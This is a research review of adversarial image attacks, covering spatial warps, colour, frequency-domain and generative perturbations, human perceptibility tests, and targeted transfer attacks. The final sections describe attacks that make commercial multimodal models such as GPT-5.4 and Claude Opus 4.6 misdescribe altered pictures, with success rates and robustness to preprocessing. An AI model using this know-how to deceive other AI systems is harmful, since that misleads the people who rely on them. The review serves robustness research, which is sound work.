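Xiao et al. then tested their images on networks trained against pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, stAdv still succeeded 30% to 49% of the time, compared with 5% to 23% for two pixel-space attacks. They appear to have made the images on undefended networks, so these figures understate what a white-box attacker could do. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) directly attacked a network trained against pixel changes. The network's accuracy was 30.6% against the pixel changes it had trained on and 16.0% against stAdv.

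Blurring doesn't move pixels back to where they were. After a 3 × 3 averaging blur, undefended CIFAR-10 networks classified 45% to 50% of the stAdv images correctly, compared with around 70% for single-step gradient attacks. When Xiao and colleagues included the blur in the attack, stAdv succeeded nearly every time.

### Hue, saturation and colour curves

Colour attacks leave every pixel in place. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) describes each pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (colourfulness) and value (the largest of its red, green and blue numbers). The attack shifts the hue of all pixels by one random amount and the saturation by another, and leaves the value unchanged. It tries up to 1,000 shifts per image, starting with small changes in saturation.

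A third of a turn around the colour wheel changes an orange pixel of (200, 100, 50) to a green one of (50, 200, 100). This changes the red channel by 150 levels, where a normal perturbation budget allows 8. But neighbouring pixels of similar colour change in similar ways, so the picture looks recoloured rather than noisy.

The attack cut the accuracy of a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first random hue shift was enough to cause misclassification for more than 14% of images. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues did little better, falling from 87.3% to 8.4%. A VGG-16 trained on randomly recoloured images kept an accuracy of 69.1% under attack, though Hosseini and Poovendran expected it to remain vulnerable to other semantic changes.

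The same attack was much less successful on larger photographs. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) ran it on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and it succeeded on 14.2% of images.

ReColorAdv, by Laidlaw and Feizi, is both more flexible and more constrained. It applies a single function to the colour of every pixel, so all pixels of the same red become the same new red, wherever they are. The attacker sets the function's output at the points of a grid in colour space, interpolates between them, and optimises the grid values by gradient descent. A constraint limits how far any colour may move, and a penalty keeps similar colours moving in similar directions.

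In ordinary red-green-blue coordinates, the limit was about 25 levels out of 255. Laidlaw and Feizi also used CIELUV, a colour space in which equal distances look roughly equally different to people. This version produced less noticeable changes and fooled networks more often:

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | ReColorAdv (CIELUV) | Pixel changes up to 8/255 | ReColorAdv, stAdv and pixel changes together |
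|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained against pixel changes | 84.8% | 50.6% | 30.6% | 2.2% |
| TRADES | 84.4% | 59.2% | 53.6% | 5.7% |

Training against pixel changes helped a good deal against ReColorAdv, unlike against Hosseini and Poovendran's hue shifts. A likely reason is that ReColorAdv limits how far each colour moves, while a hue shift can turn a red car green. A claim that a model is robust to colour attacks therefore means little unless the researchers say how far the colours may move.

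Combining two attacks allows changes that neither could make alone. Suppose two pixels both have the value 200, and the attacker may darken the whole image by up to 10% and then change each pixel by up to 8 levels. The attacker can turn the pixels into 188 and 180. Changing each pixel by up to 8 levels cannot reach 180 on its own, and darkening alone cannot make two equal pixels differ. Laidlaw and Feizi proved that this combination allows such additional changes for any image that isn't too dark.

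Converting images to greyscale is a weak defence against ReColorAdv, which reduced a greyscale network's accuracy from 88.3% to 4.1%. The attack also changes brightness, which greyscale conversion preserves.

Adversarial Colour Enhancement (ACE) works like the curves tool in a photo editor. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) describes the attack as dividing the range from 0 to 1 into K equal pieces and learning how much the output rises over each piece. A rise of 1/K everywhere leaves the image unchanged, and a penalty keeps the rises near that value. With four pieces and rises of 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20, an input of 0.5 becomes 0.60. Xie and colleagues saw broad low-frequency colour shifts in this attack. A curve keeps flat areas flat, so it adds no grain, but it changes the contrast at edges.

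Other colour attacks treat different regions of the picture differently. *ColorFool* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) divides the picture into regions and limits each colour change to a range that people see as natural. Skin, for example, has far fewer plausible colours than a wall. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) presents cAdv, an attack that steers a network that colours in black-and-white photographs. The resulting colours are smooth and follow the outlines of objects. They often suggest the target class. For example, the attack adds green when the target is "golf cart", because photographs of golf carts usually contain a lot of grass.

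### Attacks made through generative models

Instead of choosing the type of change by hand, an attacker can leave it to a generative model, which has learned what images look like. The *Latent Transfer Attack* of March 2026 uses the part of the image generator Stable Diffusion that compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers, called the latent code, and rebuilds the picture from it. The attack proceeds as follows:

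1. Compress the original image into its latent code.
2. Rebuild the image, resize and crop it in four random ways, and compute the average loss of a substitute classifier.
3. Change the latent code to raise that loss, with a penalty for every pixel value that moves by more than 16/255.
4. Repeat for 150 steps, and smooth the change to the latent code every tenth step.

The changes transferred well, especially from convolutional networks to transformers. *Latent Transfer Attack* reports an average success rate of 86.5% on four transformer models with a ResNet-50 as the substitute, compared with 72.8% for the best competing attack. Across five defences, some of which try to clean the image first, the average success rates were 70.8% and 47.9%.

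The paper attributes this to the perturbations' low-frequency spectrum, which fell faster towards high frequencies than that of any rival attack. It argues that smooth changes affect features that different architectures share, and that they are hard for purification to separate from the image.

Larger changes may also explain some of the attack's lead over attacks that keep strictly to their budget. The attack enforces its budget of 16/255 only through a penalty, and it exceeded that budget. The paper reports an average signal-to-noise ratio of 22.3 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 20 levels per value. If every value had stayed within 16 levels, the ratio could not have fallen below about 24.0. Compressing and rebuilding the picture without any attack already changes values by about 13 levels.

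People usually noticed the changes made by the *Latent Transfer Attack*. Eight participants saw single images and said whether each was original or modified. They judged 91.5% of the untouched images to be original, but only 19.0% of the attacked ones. For two pixel-space attacks, the figures were 11.5% and 19.2%. Participants judged 57.0% of the images from DiffAttack to be original. DiffAttack also works through Stable Diffusion but constrains the edit using the model's attention maps. It transferred far less well, with an average success rate of 51.1% from a ResNet-50. The study is small, but it doesn't support the idea that smooth changes are hard to see.

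### Who decides that the meaning is unchanged?

Semantic attacks do not tightly limit how much an image can change, so there must be some other reason to believe that the correct label still applies. Otherwise, an attacker could replace a cat with a dog and count the changed prediction as an error.

Hosseini and Poovendran defined an adversarial example as an image that looks like the same object to a person but different to the model. They justified hue shifts by pointing out that people name objects by shape more than by colour. Their definition excludes earlier images made with generative networks, which look natural but may show a different class. Engstrom and colleagues had argued that an ℓp norm doesn't fully define similarity, because many images that look alike are far apart in the norm, even though images that are close in it look alike. They limited how far they rotated and shifted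 images to keep them similar, and Laidlaw and Feizi limited the colour change for the same reason.

These limits are the researchers' judgements, and others disagree with them. *ALA* (2022), which attacks by changing lightness, dismisses rotations and similar transformations as too suspicious. Hosseini and Poovendran also thought that black borders and tilted objects looked unnatural. But an edit can look suspicious without changing the meaning of an image. If a photograph of a ship is tilted and has black corners, people can easily tell that it has been edited and still recognise the ship. The visible edit matters only if someone looks at the image before it reaches the model.

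Fazlija and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example using separate criteria for labels and realism. Most people must give the altered image the same label as the original, and the model must give it a different one. People must also rate altered images as about as real as unaltered ones.

They tested the last condition on 346 people, after screening for colour blindness and inattention. Each participant saw 50 real photographs and 50 images from one attack, and rated each from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack would pass if the average ratings of real and altered images differed by no more than 0.2. The attacks targeted the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

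| Attack | Kind | Success against the model | Rating of altered images | Rating of real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shifts | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Generative | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Generative | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Generative | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

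None of the attacks came close to passing. Natural Color Fool, which recolours each region using colours typical of that kind of object, fooled the model most often and people least often. AdvPP was the hardest to spot but rarely fooled the model. It also made people doubt the real photographs, whose average rating fell to 0.59.

Earlier studies had reported more favourable results. Xiao and colleagues showed people an stAdv image and its original side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. Across 2,740 answers from 93 people, the warped image was chosen 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected if nobody could tell. DiffAttack did much better with the eight participants in the *Latent Transfer Attack* study than with Fazlija and colleagues' raters. The difference in target models probably explains part of this gap. Fazlija and colleagues attacked a robust network,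 which may require larger changes to the image, whereas the eight participants saw images made on ordinary networks. Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks, none of them geometric, so their results don't contradict the stAdv result, which applies to images made on an undefended model.

Automated measures are a poor substitute for human raters. Fazlija and colleagues computed a version of the Fréchet distance, the kind of score Luo and colleagues used to argue that their high-frequency attack was hard to see. By this measure, Natural Color Fool was the most realistic of the six attacks. The comparison is somewhat unfair because this distance tends to be higher for small sets of images, and there were about 2,700 images from Natural Color Fool but only about 240 from AdvPP. Scores that compare each altered image with its original avoid that problem, but even the best of the 15 tested rarely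 had a correlation above 0.3 with human ratings.

These three human studies asked people whether an image looks edited or realistic, but not what object it shows. The researchers judged for themselves whether the original label still applied. The risk of a wrong label is small for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, since a blue frog is still a frog. The risk is larger for ImageNet, because colour helps to define some of its 1,000 classes. In one sample image in *SCOOTER*, Natural Color Fool added prominent red colouring to a photograph labelled "green lizard".

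## Direct comparisons of the attacks

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because researchers attacked different models under different budgets. Some researchers run several attacks on the same models, but they still have to decide when a change to pixel values, a change of phase and a warp count as equally large. That decision can determine which attack has the highest success rate.

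### Pixels, amplitude and phase

Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, built one attack with three main versions. The first adds a perturbation to the pixel values, the second multiplies the amplitude of each Fourier wave by some factor, and the third adds an angle to each wave's phase. Each version minimises

λ · ‖x′ − x‖₂ − L

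where x is the original image, x′ the altered one and L the classification loss. There is no fixed budget. A larger λ keeps the change smaller, and the researchers tried eight values from 1 to 1,000,000.

The attacks were compared at equal image quality, measured by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). A PSNR of 30 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 8 levels out of 255 in each pixel value, 40 decibels to 2.6 levels, and 50 decibels to 0.8. PSNR depends only on the ℓ2 size of the change, but three measures designed to reflect human vision gave similar results.

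All three attacks fooled every model almost every time when they could degrade the image enough. With smaller changes, the pixel attack was most effective against two ResNets, while the phase attack was most effective against two standard vision transformers and a Swin transformer. Another transformer, DeiT-S, was most vulnerable to the pixel attack, perhaps because it was trained partly to imitate a convolutional network. A version trained without this imitation was most vulnerable to the phase attack.

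The choice of attack affects which architecture looks safer. The transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets under the pixel attack, but more vulnerable under the amplitude and phase attacks. This pattern did not hold above 45 to 50 decibels, where few attacks succeeded.

The phase attack distorted mainly high frequencies in images made to fool a ResNet-50, and mainly low frequencies in images made to fool transformers. Restricting the attack to the highest frequency band made it stronger against the ResNet-50 but much weaker against the transformer ViT-B. This agrees with what Ortega Caro et al. and Chen et al. found about transformers and low frequencies.

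These rankings partly reflect how well each search worked. A pixel attack can produce any image, including the one the phase attack finds, so a perfect search over pixels could not do worse than the phase attack at the same PSNR. Similarly, a perfect search over all frequencies could not do worse than one over the highest band. Kim and colleagues also found that changing pixels, amplitudes and phases together did no better than changing pixels alone.

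Their explanation is that transformers' response to pixel perturbations is strongly curved. As they scaled a pixel perturbation up from zero, the direction in which the transformer's internal features moved changed sharply, but it barely changed with a phase perturbation. Gradient steps work best when the response is nearly linear, so phases may be easier to search.

Two more tests examined how much the models rely on phase. In one, the researchers combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another, as in the zebra and cheetah pictures. ViT-B assigned 33.9% of these hybrids to the phase image's class and 0.3% to the amplitude image's class. The ResNet-50 recognised hardly any of them, assigning 2.0% to the phase image's class and 0.1% to the amplitude image's class.

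The other test is less informative. ViT-B kept 85.6% accuracy when the researchers reduced all amplitudes by 90%, and both models were more sensitive to reductions in phase than in amplitude. But reducing all amplitudes by the same proportion only darkens the image, whereas shrinking the phases moves the waves out of line and scrambles the image.

### The Gabor-frame attack

Kouni and colleagues designed a different kind of frequency attack, which describes a perturbation with Gabor waves. These waves fade out on either side of a central point instead of running evenly across the image. Shifting the centre and changing the frequency produces an overcomplete set of waves, called a frame. The waves overlap, and there are more of them than are needed to represent the image (448 for a row of 224 pixels).

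Because of the overlap, a single change to the image affects many coefficients, and adding up their squares would count it repeatedly. The attack therefore gives less weight to waves that overlap heavily with others. If w is the list of coefficients for a perturbation δ, and D holds the weights, the size of the perturbation is

‖w‖_D = √(w\* D w) = √(δᵀ M δ)

The matrix M combines the transform and the weights, so the attack can compute the perturbation's weighted size directly from the pixel changes δ. The budget is δᵀMδ ≤ ε². It allows an ellipsoid of perturbations instead of the ball allowed by an ordinary ℓ2 budget, and the ellipsoid extends furthest in the directions that M weights least.

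Suppose an image can change in only two directions, a and b, and the budget is 4a² + b² ≤ 64. The attack can move up to 4 units along a alone or 8 along b alone. Each step points along M⁻¹g, where g is the gradient, and has a fixed weighted length. If the gradient is equal in both directions, the step goes four times as far along b, because moving along b uses less of the budget.

If the attack reaches a = 6 and b = 6, the weighted sum is 180, which is over the limit. The projection then finds the nearest allowed point, which Kouni and colleagues proved to be

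(I + 2cM)⁻¹ δ

Here I is the identity matrix, and a simple numerical search finds the c that puts the result on the boundary. In the example, c is about 0.112 and the new point is a = 3.2, b = 4.9. An ordinary ℓ2 projection would have shrunk a and b by the same proportion.

This attack differs from ordinary ℓ2 PGD in its norm. The transform affects the attack only through M. If the transform were orthonormal and the weights equal, M would be a multiple of the identity and the attack would be ordinary ℓ2 PGD.

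Kouni and colleagues compared their attack with AutoAttack and with Fourier PGD, the masked-gradient attack of Zhang, Luo and colleagues. They generated adversarial images on each model in a group and tested them on the others. The defended models came from RobustBench, a public collection of robust networks. The table gives average transfer success rates, along with the perturbation budgets of the two baselines.

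| Target models | Baseline budget | Gabor-frame attack | AutoAttack | Fourier PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 4/255 | 74.5% | 33.6% | 32.8% |
| ImageNet, standard | 8/255 | 75.4% | 44.0% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, defended | 4/255 | 63.4% | 30.9% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, defended | 8/255 | 63.5% | 41.6% | 39.7% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 8/255 | 96.5% | 90.1% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 16/255 | 96.9% | 89.6% | 77.6% |
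| CIFAR-100, defended | 8/255 | 85.1% | 44.4% | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-100, defended | 16/255 | 83.8% | 64.9% | 58.5% |

### Equal volume is not equal visibility

The Gabor-frame attack's lead is large, but it depends on how Kouni and colleagues matched the budgets. They sized the ellipsoid to have the same volume as the baselines' ℓ∞ box, but shapes with equal volumes can allow very different changes. For example, doubling the allowed change in half of the directions and halving it in the rest keeps the volume the same, but lets an attack that needs only the first half make changes twice as large.

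The published settings suggest that this could matter a great deal. Under the paper's formulas, these settings leave only two frequencies along each axis, zero and the highest the image can hold, and each Gabor wave is as wide as the image. In this frame, the weighted size of a wave of 56 cycles along a 224-pixel row is roughly half a million times smaller than that of a uniform change with the same ℓ2 size. If the experiments used these settings as written, the budget was strict for the broadest and finest patterns and extremely loose for those in between. Deng and Karam's single-band perturbations also worked best at middle frequencies.

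A loose budget would also explain why doubling it helped the Gabor-frame attack so little. On standard ImageNet models, that attack gained 0.9 percentage points, while AutoAttack gained 10.4 and Fourier PGD 9.9. Kouni and colleagues report that their altered images were structurally more similar to the originals than the baselines' images were, which is some evidence against very large changes. But they give these scores for only a few example images and did not ask people to judge the pictures.

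The baselines are weak for a test of transfer. AutoAttack measures robustness when the attacker has full access to the model, and it has no component meant to make images transfer. Kouni and colleagues did not compare against the spectrum simulation attack or any other method designed for transfer. On the source models, where AutoAttack is a suitable baseline, the two attacks did about equally well against standard networks.

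Because the "spatial-based" baseline, AutoAttack, is a pixel-space attack, the results do not show whether frequency attacks are stronger than rotations or warps.

### Combining pixel and frequency objectives

*NumbOD* combines the two approaches against object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NumbOD*, selected the boxes that best matched the real objects and attacked them with two sets of objectives:

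- The pixel-space part pushes the corners of each box towards the top-left corner of the picture. It also lowers the score of the correct label and raises the score for "background".
- The frequency part uses a wavelet transform to split the image. It rewards changes to the finest detail and penalises changes to the low frequencies.

Both parts of the attack shape a single perturbation with a budget of 8/255. The researchers attacked nine detectors with full access to each and measured mean average precision, a score out of 100 in which a predicted box is correct if it overlaps the real object enough and has the right label. On MS-COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, the detectors scored between 47.6 and 60.8 before the attack and between 0.3 and 5.5 after it.

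*NumbOD* reduced the score of the Faster R-CNN detector from 51.0 to 0.4. PGD with the same budget reduced it to 4.0, and the best of five other attacks reduced it to 1.5. On VFNet, a newer detector, *NumbOD* reduced the score to 5.5, while two rival attacks reduced it to 12.9 and 13.5.

Zhou and colleagues found that the full attack did better than versions without some of its objectives, so the frequency part probably helps. But it can't account for much of the total damage to Faster R-CNN, since PGD removed 47 of the 51 points without it. The full attack also differs from PGD in its choice of boxes and its loss, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of frequency.

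### Frequency and geometry in the transfer benchmark

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which tests attacks under shared settings, provides the stronger rivals that the Gabor-frame comparison lacks. Some of its attacks transform the image before computing each gradient, and the transformations include both frequency changes and geometric ones:

| Method | Transformation before each gradient | Average success | Success on ViT | Success after diffusion purification |
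|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum | None | 38.3% | 14.5% | 13.3% |
| Spectrum simulation | Randomly rescales cosine coefficients | 68.7% | 50.7% | 35.0% |
| MFI | Adds high frequencies from other images | 67.8% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| DeCoWA | Warps the image | 74.4% | 59.8% | 41.3% |
| BSR | Shuffles and rotates blocks | 74.0% | 54.3% | 32.4% |
| OPS | Combines many operations with random noise | 91.2% | 90.6% | 88.9% |

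The average covers 13 targets, including the source model and five defences. Diffusion purification is meant to clean the image with a generative model before classification.

Warping and block rotation had slightly better averages than the two frequency methods, but MFI did best of these four after purification. OPS did much better than all four. Variety in the transformations may therefore matter more than whether they are geometric or frequency-based.

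DeCoWA warps a temporary copy of the image to get a better gradient, but the final perturbation still changes each pixel value by at most 16/255, so these are not geometric attacks in the usual sense. The benchmark compares ways of searching for pixel changes rather than the changes themselves.

Its success rates also count images that the target would have misclassified without an attack. That probably explains why even weak attacks scored about 40% against the adversarially trained target.

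### High-frequency and geometric attacks on the same models

Few studies run a high-frequency attack and a geometric attack on the same model and then compare the two. An early exception comes close. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested networks on 100 ImageNet classes with eight attacks, including these three:

- JPEG, which runs PGD on the cosine coefficients of small image blocks.
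- Gabor, which covers the picture with wavy noise and optimises the direction and width of the waves.
- Elastic, a smooth warp based on stAdv.

The sizes of these attacks have no common unit, since one limits coefficients and another limits how far pixels move. Kang and colleagues therefore judged an attack's strength by how accurate a network can remain after adversarial training against it. They picked six sizes of each attack so that these accuracies fell in similar steps. A network's score for an attack is its total accuracy over the six sizes, as a percentage of the total for the networks trained against that attack.

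An undefended ResNet-50 scored 1.8 against JPEG, 4.9 against Gabor and 24.9 against Elastic. Its average accuracy was about 1% on the JPEG images, 3% on the Gabor images and 17% on the images warped by Elastic. The other seven undefended networks in the test also did much better against Elastic than against JPEG.

This suggests that standard networks are more exposed to frequency attacks than to warps of comparable strength. But the JPEG attack can change any cosine coefficient, including low-frequency ones, so the test doesn't isolate high frequencies. The calibration also measures how hard an attack is to train against, not how visible it is. All the networks date from 2020 or earlier.

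*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025), a more recent defence study, uses many of the same attacks. It tested models against 12 types of attack, including ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations, stAdv, ReColorAdv, JPEG and Elastic, and took the budgets for stAdv and ReColorAdv from the original papers. This is reasonable for comparing defences, because every defence faces the same attacks, but it doesn't support a ranking of the attacks, since nobody had set those budgets to be equally strong or equally visible.

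### Criteria for a fair comparison

For attacks that have to escape notice, the most relevant comparison matches budgets by how visible the changes are to people. Two attacks on the cosine coefficients of image blocks show how much the limits matter. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain* (2024) capped all coefficients equally. The attack usually worked, but it left visible patterns, and so many changes were exactly at the cap that a simple detector caught every altered image. *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) set a separate cap for each coefficient, based on the smallest change people are likely to notice. Its images generally looked better than those of a pixel-space attack.

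Testing at a single perturbation budget can also be misleading. In Kang and colleagues' study, an ℓ2-trained network seemed to resist small warps, but tests with larger ones showed that its ℓ2 robustness did not carry over to warping. Kim and colleagues found that the ranking of models changed with attack strength. Researchers should therefore compare attacks over a range of strengths.

An attack's baselines need to suit the task and use similar computing power. An attack that averages 20 gradients per step should be compared with others that do the same. A transfer attack should be compared with the best existing transfer attacks, since Wang and colleagues found that some published methods do not outperform older ones.

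Researchers can test whether working with frequencies helps by changing only that element of an attack. Long and colleagues did this for the spectrum simulation attack, and the frequency version transferred better from all four substitute networks they tried.

No study meets all these criteria across pixel-space, frequency and semantic attacks, so the table below combines results from different experiments. The spectra column has the strongest support. Xie and colleagues found that five attacks, including the stAdv warp and a colour attack, formed separate groups when sorted by frequency content.

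| Attack family | What changes | Typical spectrum | Visibility | Transfer | Effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-space | Individual pixel values, within a budget | Varies with the model; mostly middle and high relative to the image's own content | Low at small budgets, often noticeable at 16/255 | Poor for plain PGD, much better with methods designed for transfer | Often weakens it, unless the attacker allows for the blur |
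| High-frequency | Edges, fine texture and noise | High by design | Lowest for a given pixel budget | Mixed | Removes much of it |
| Low-frequency | Broad, smooth patterns | Low, with some fine residue from sign steps | High, even at small budgets, according to Deng and Karam | Good against some defended models, with no advantage between undefended ones | Leaves most of it |
| Geometric | Positions of pixels | Mainly phase; larger shifts affect mostly broad waves | Rotations are obvious; people rarely spotted stAdv warps | Some stAdv images fool other networks; rotations need only a few guesses | Does not move pixels back, though it corrects some stAdv errors |
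| Colour | Hue, saturation or colour curves | Mostly low | Often obvious in human tests | Little direct evidence; random hue shifts need no substitute model | Leaves most of it; a colour attack can also defeat a filter-based defence |
| Generative | Content, through an image model's internal code | Mostly low for *Latent Transfer Attack* | Usually noticeable, but varies by method | Strong for *Latent Transfer Attack*, weaker for DiffAttack | Little direct evidence; smooth changes should survive |

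## Tests on commercial models and physical objects

In most of the experiments so far, the model received the exact pixel values the attacker chose. A commercial service may resize or compress a picture before its model processes it, and few vendors publish the details. A pattern on a real object must still work after it is printed and then photographed in changing light. Attacks have worked in both settings, although these steps often remove fine detail.

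### FRA-Attack on 15 multimodal models

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, which introduced FRA-Attack in May 2026, reports the widest test of a frequency attack on commercial models. FRA-Attack is a targeted transfer attack that alters a source picture, perhaps of a panda, until models describe it as a target picture, perhaps of a bicycle. It uses three public CLIP encoders as substitutes for the commercial models and makes their internal representation of the altered picture resemble that of the target.

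FRA-Attack uses frequency in two places. These CLIP encoders are vision transformers, which compute a list of numbers, or features, for each patch of a picture. Neighbouring patches tend to have similar features, and what they share mostly repeats the encoder's summary of the whole picture. FRA-Attack applies a cosine transform along the sequence of patches and removes the slowly varying part. The remaining part describes how patches differ, which tends to pick out the main object. The attack matches both this remaining part and the overall summary to the target.

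The second place is the gradient with respect to the pixels. Like several earlier transfer methods, the attack treats fine detail in this gradient as noise specific to the substitute models and weakens it before each step.

These two choices are compatible because they concern different frequencies. With patches 16 pixels wide, features that alternate from one patch to the next have the highest frequency the patch grid can represent. That pattern repeats every 32 pixels, or seven times across a 224-pixel image, which is a low image frequency.

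The researchers used 1,000 pairs of pictures and limited the perturbation to 16/255. Each model described the altered picture and the target picture. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.5 counted as success. The table shows results for one model from each of the seven vendors and includes M-Attack-V2, the strongest earlier attack in the test, for comparison.

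| Model | M-Attack-V2 | FRA-Attack | FRA-Attack, rating above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 37.9% | 44.5% | 26.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64.5% | 76.8% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 47.5% | 50.8% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B (Meta) | 52.3% | 57.3% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 56.3% | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| GLM-4.6V (Zhipu) | 77.9% | 87.1% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (Alibaba) | 69.6% | 77.6% | 60.1% |

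The success rates depend heavily on the threshold. On the judge's scale, a rating between 0.5 and 0.7 means the descriptions share a subject but differ in perspective or lack details. With a threshold of 0.9, success fell to 12.1% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.8% on GPT-5.4. The test counts only descriptions that resemble the target, so an attack that fails may still have made the model misread the picture.

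Three of the 15 models are versions of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with step-by-step reasoning switched on. Reasoning changed FRA-Attack's success rate by less than three percentage points for each model. The researchers suggest that the attack corrupts the model's perception of the image before reasoning begins, so further reasoning doesn't correct the error.

The frequency methods account for only part of the success. Averaged over the three commercial models in the table, FRA-Attack reached 57.4% and M-Attack-V2 50.0%. FRA-Attack's average fell to 54.9% without gradient smoothing and to 53.6% without the transform of the patch features. On Gemini 3 Flash, the attack did slightly better without smoothing. In a smaller test on six models, the best smoothing setting raised average success from 62.8% to 69.0%, but the strongest setting lowered it to 53.5%. M-Attack-V2 ran without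 a feature that uses extra target pictures, so its published version might have scored closer to FRA-Attack.

The size of the perturbation mattered more than either frequency method. On 100 pairs, average success against the same three commercial models was 4.0% at a budget of 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. Using one substitute model instead of three cut the success rate to between 6% and 23%, depending on the commercial model. SSA-CWA, an older attack that randomises the spectrum, failed in all 100 attempts on each of the six standard commercial models. High transfer rates between image classifiers are therefore weak evidence that an attack can make a commercial model describe a chosen picture.

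### Compression, blurring and cropping

The researchers also processed the altered pictures before sending them to the models. The rates below for unprocessed pictures come from another of their tests on 100 pairs.

| Model | No processing | JPEG, quality 75 | Gaussian blur | Crop to 90%, then enlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 80% | 29% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 48% | 3% | 59% |
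| Gemini 3 Flash | 55% | 55% | 22% | 63% |

Blurring was the only step that stopped most of the attacks, and it worked best on GPT-5.4. JPEG compression made little difference, and cropping did not help. With 100 pairs per cell, differences of a few points could be chance.

The researchers attribute FRA-Attack's resistance to its smoother gradients, which should leave less for a low-pass filter to remove. The blur results fit this explanation poorly. The blur had a standard deviation of only half a pixel, which by calculation keeps about 57% of the amplitude of the finest vertical stripes and 94% of a wave with 28 cycles across the picture. Yet average success fell to 18%, between the rates for unblurred attacks at 4/255 and 8/255. Either the attack still depends on fine detail, perhaps because the sign step restores some of it after the smoothing, or the actual blur was stronger than its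 stated settings imply.

Nobody tested an attack adapted to the blur. The pictures were only 224 pixels wide. If a service shrinks a larger photograph before analysis, it averages neighbouring pixels, which could remove fine changes much as a blur does. Outsiders cannot tell whether a vendor's resizing, encoder or training explains why Claude Opus 4.6 was easier to fool than GPT-5.4. The method was not designed for line drawings or screenshots full of text, and the evaluation covered only descriptions of pictures, not conversations or questions about them.

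### Models released since

Later commercial models remain vulnerable to this kind of transfer. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) tested a different feature-matching attack on GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average over 1,000 pairs per model, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier attack. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the better of two earlier attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time and the new one 55.7%, so a low success rate can reflect a weak attack rather than a robust model.

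Altered pictures can also fool commercial models when submitted through ordinary chat pages in a browser instead of the API. In one example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described a panda as a dog, so any processing those websites apply did not remove the perturbation. The paper's browser examples are selected and don't give a success rate.

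Newer models have not always been easier targets. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), which altered both pictures and captions and asked models whether the two matched, the small GPT-5 models resisted better than the small GPT-4.1 ones. Researchers also disagree about why attacks fail to transfer. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) attributes the failures to earlier methods relying only on the last layer of the substitute model. This explanation and the frequency-based one could both be right, since an attack can overfit to a substitute's final layer and to the fine detail in its gradient.

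### Random noise chosen by querying

FRA-Attack needs substitute models, but the attack in *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) uses neither substitutes nor gradients. It makes 10 or 20 candidates by adding random noise to a narrow band of a picture's Fourier transform, queries the target model with them, and keeps the one that moves the answer furthest in the desired direction. It repeats this for at most five rounds.

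Tests of the frequency-domain attack covered five open models from the Qwen and BLIP-2 families and used two tasks. In the first, the model rated how real a picture looked on a ten-point scale, and the noise occupied the highest 15% of the frequency range. In the second, the model wrote a caption, and the noise occupied a narrow band in the middle of the range. The noise excluded low frequencies because changes there were visible.

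Most of the shifts in realness were small. With Qwen2-VL-7B, the average rating of photographs from MS-COCO fell from 9.2 to 8.5, but the share that the model labeled real only fell from 91.6% to 91.0%. For computer-generated fantasy scenes, the share labeled real rose from 14.5% to 20.5%. The largest effect was on the bigger BLIP-2 model, which labeled 78% of one set of photographs real before the attack and 23% after it. Some models were inaccurate even without an attack. Qwen2-VL-7B labeled 96% of one set of generated outdoor scenes real.

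Captions changed moderately. Vice and colleagues measured the change by comparing CLIP's representations of the old and new captions, where 0 means no difference. They aimed for 0.5, but the averages for Qwen2-VL-7B ranged from 0.05 to 0.26. Its captions for the MS-COCO photographs lost about six of their roughly 35 tokens.

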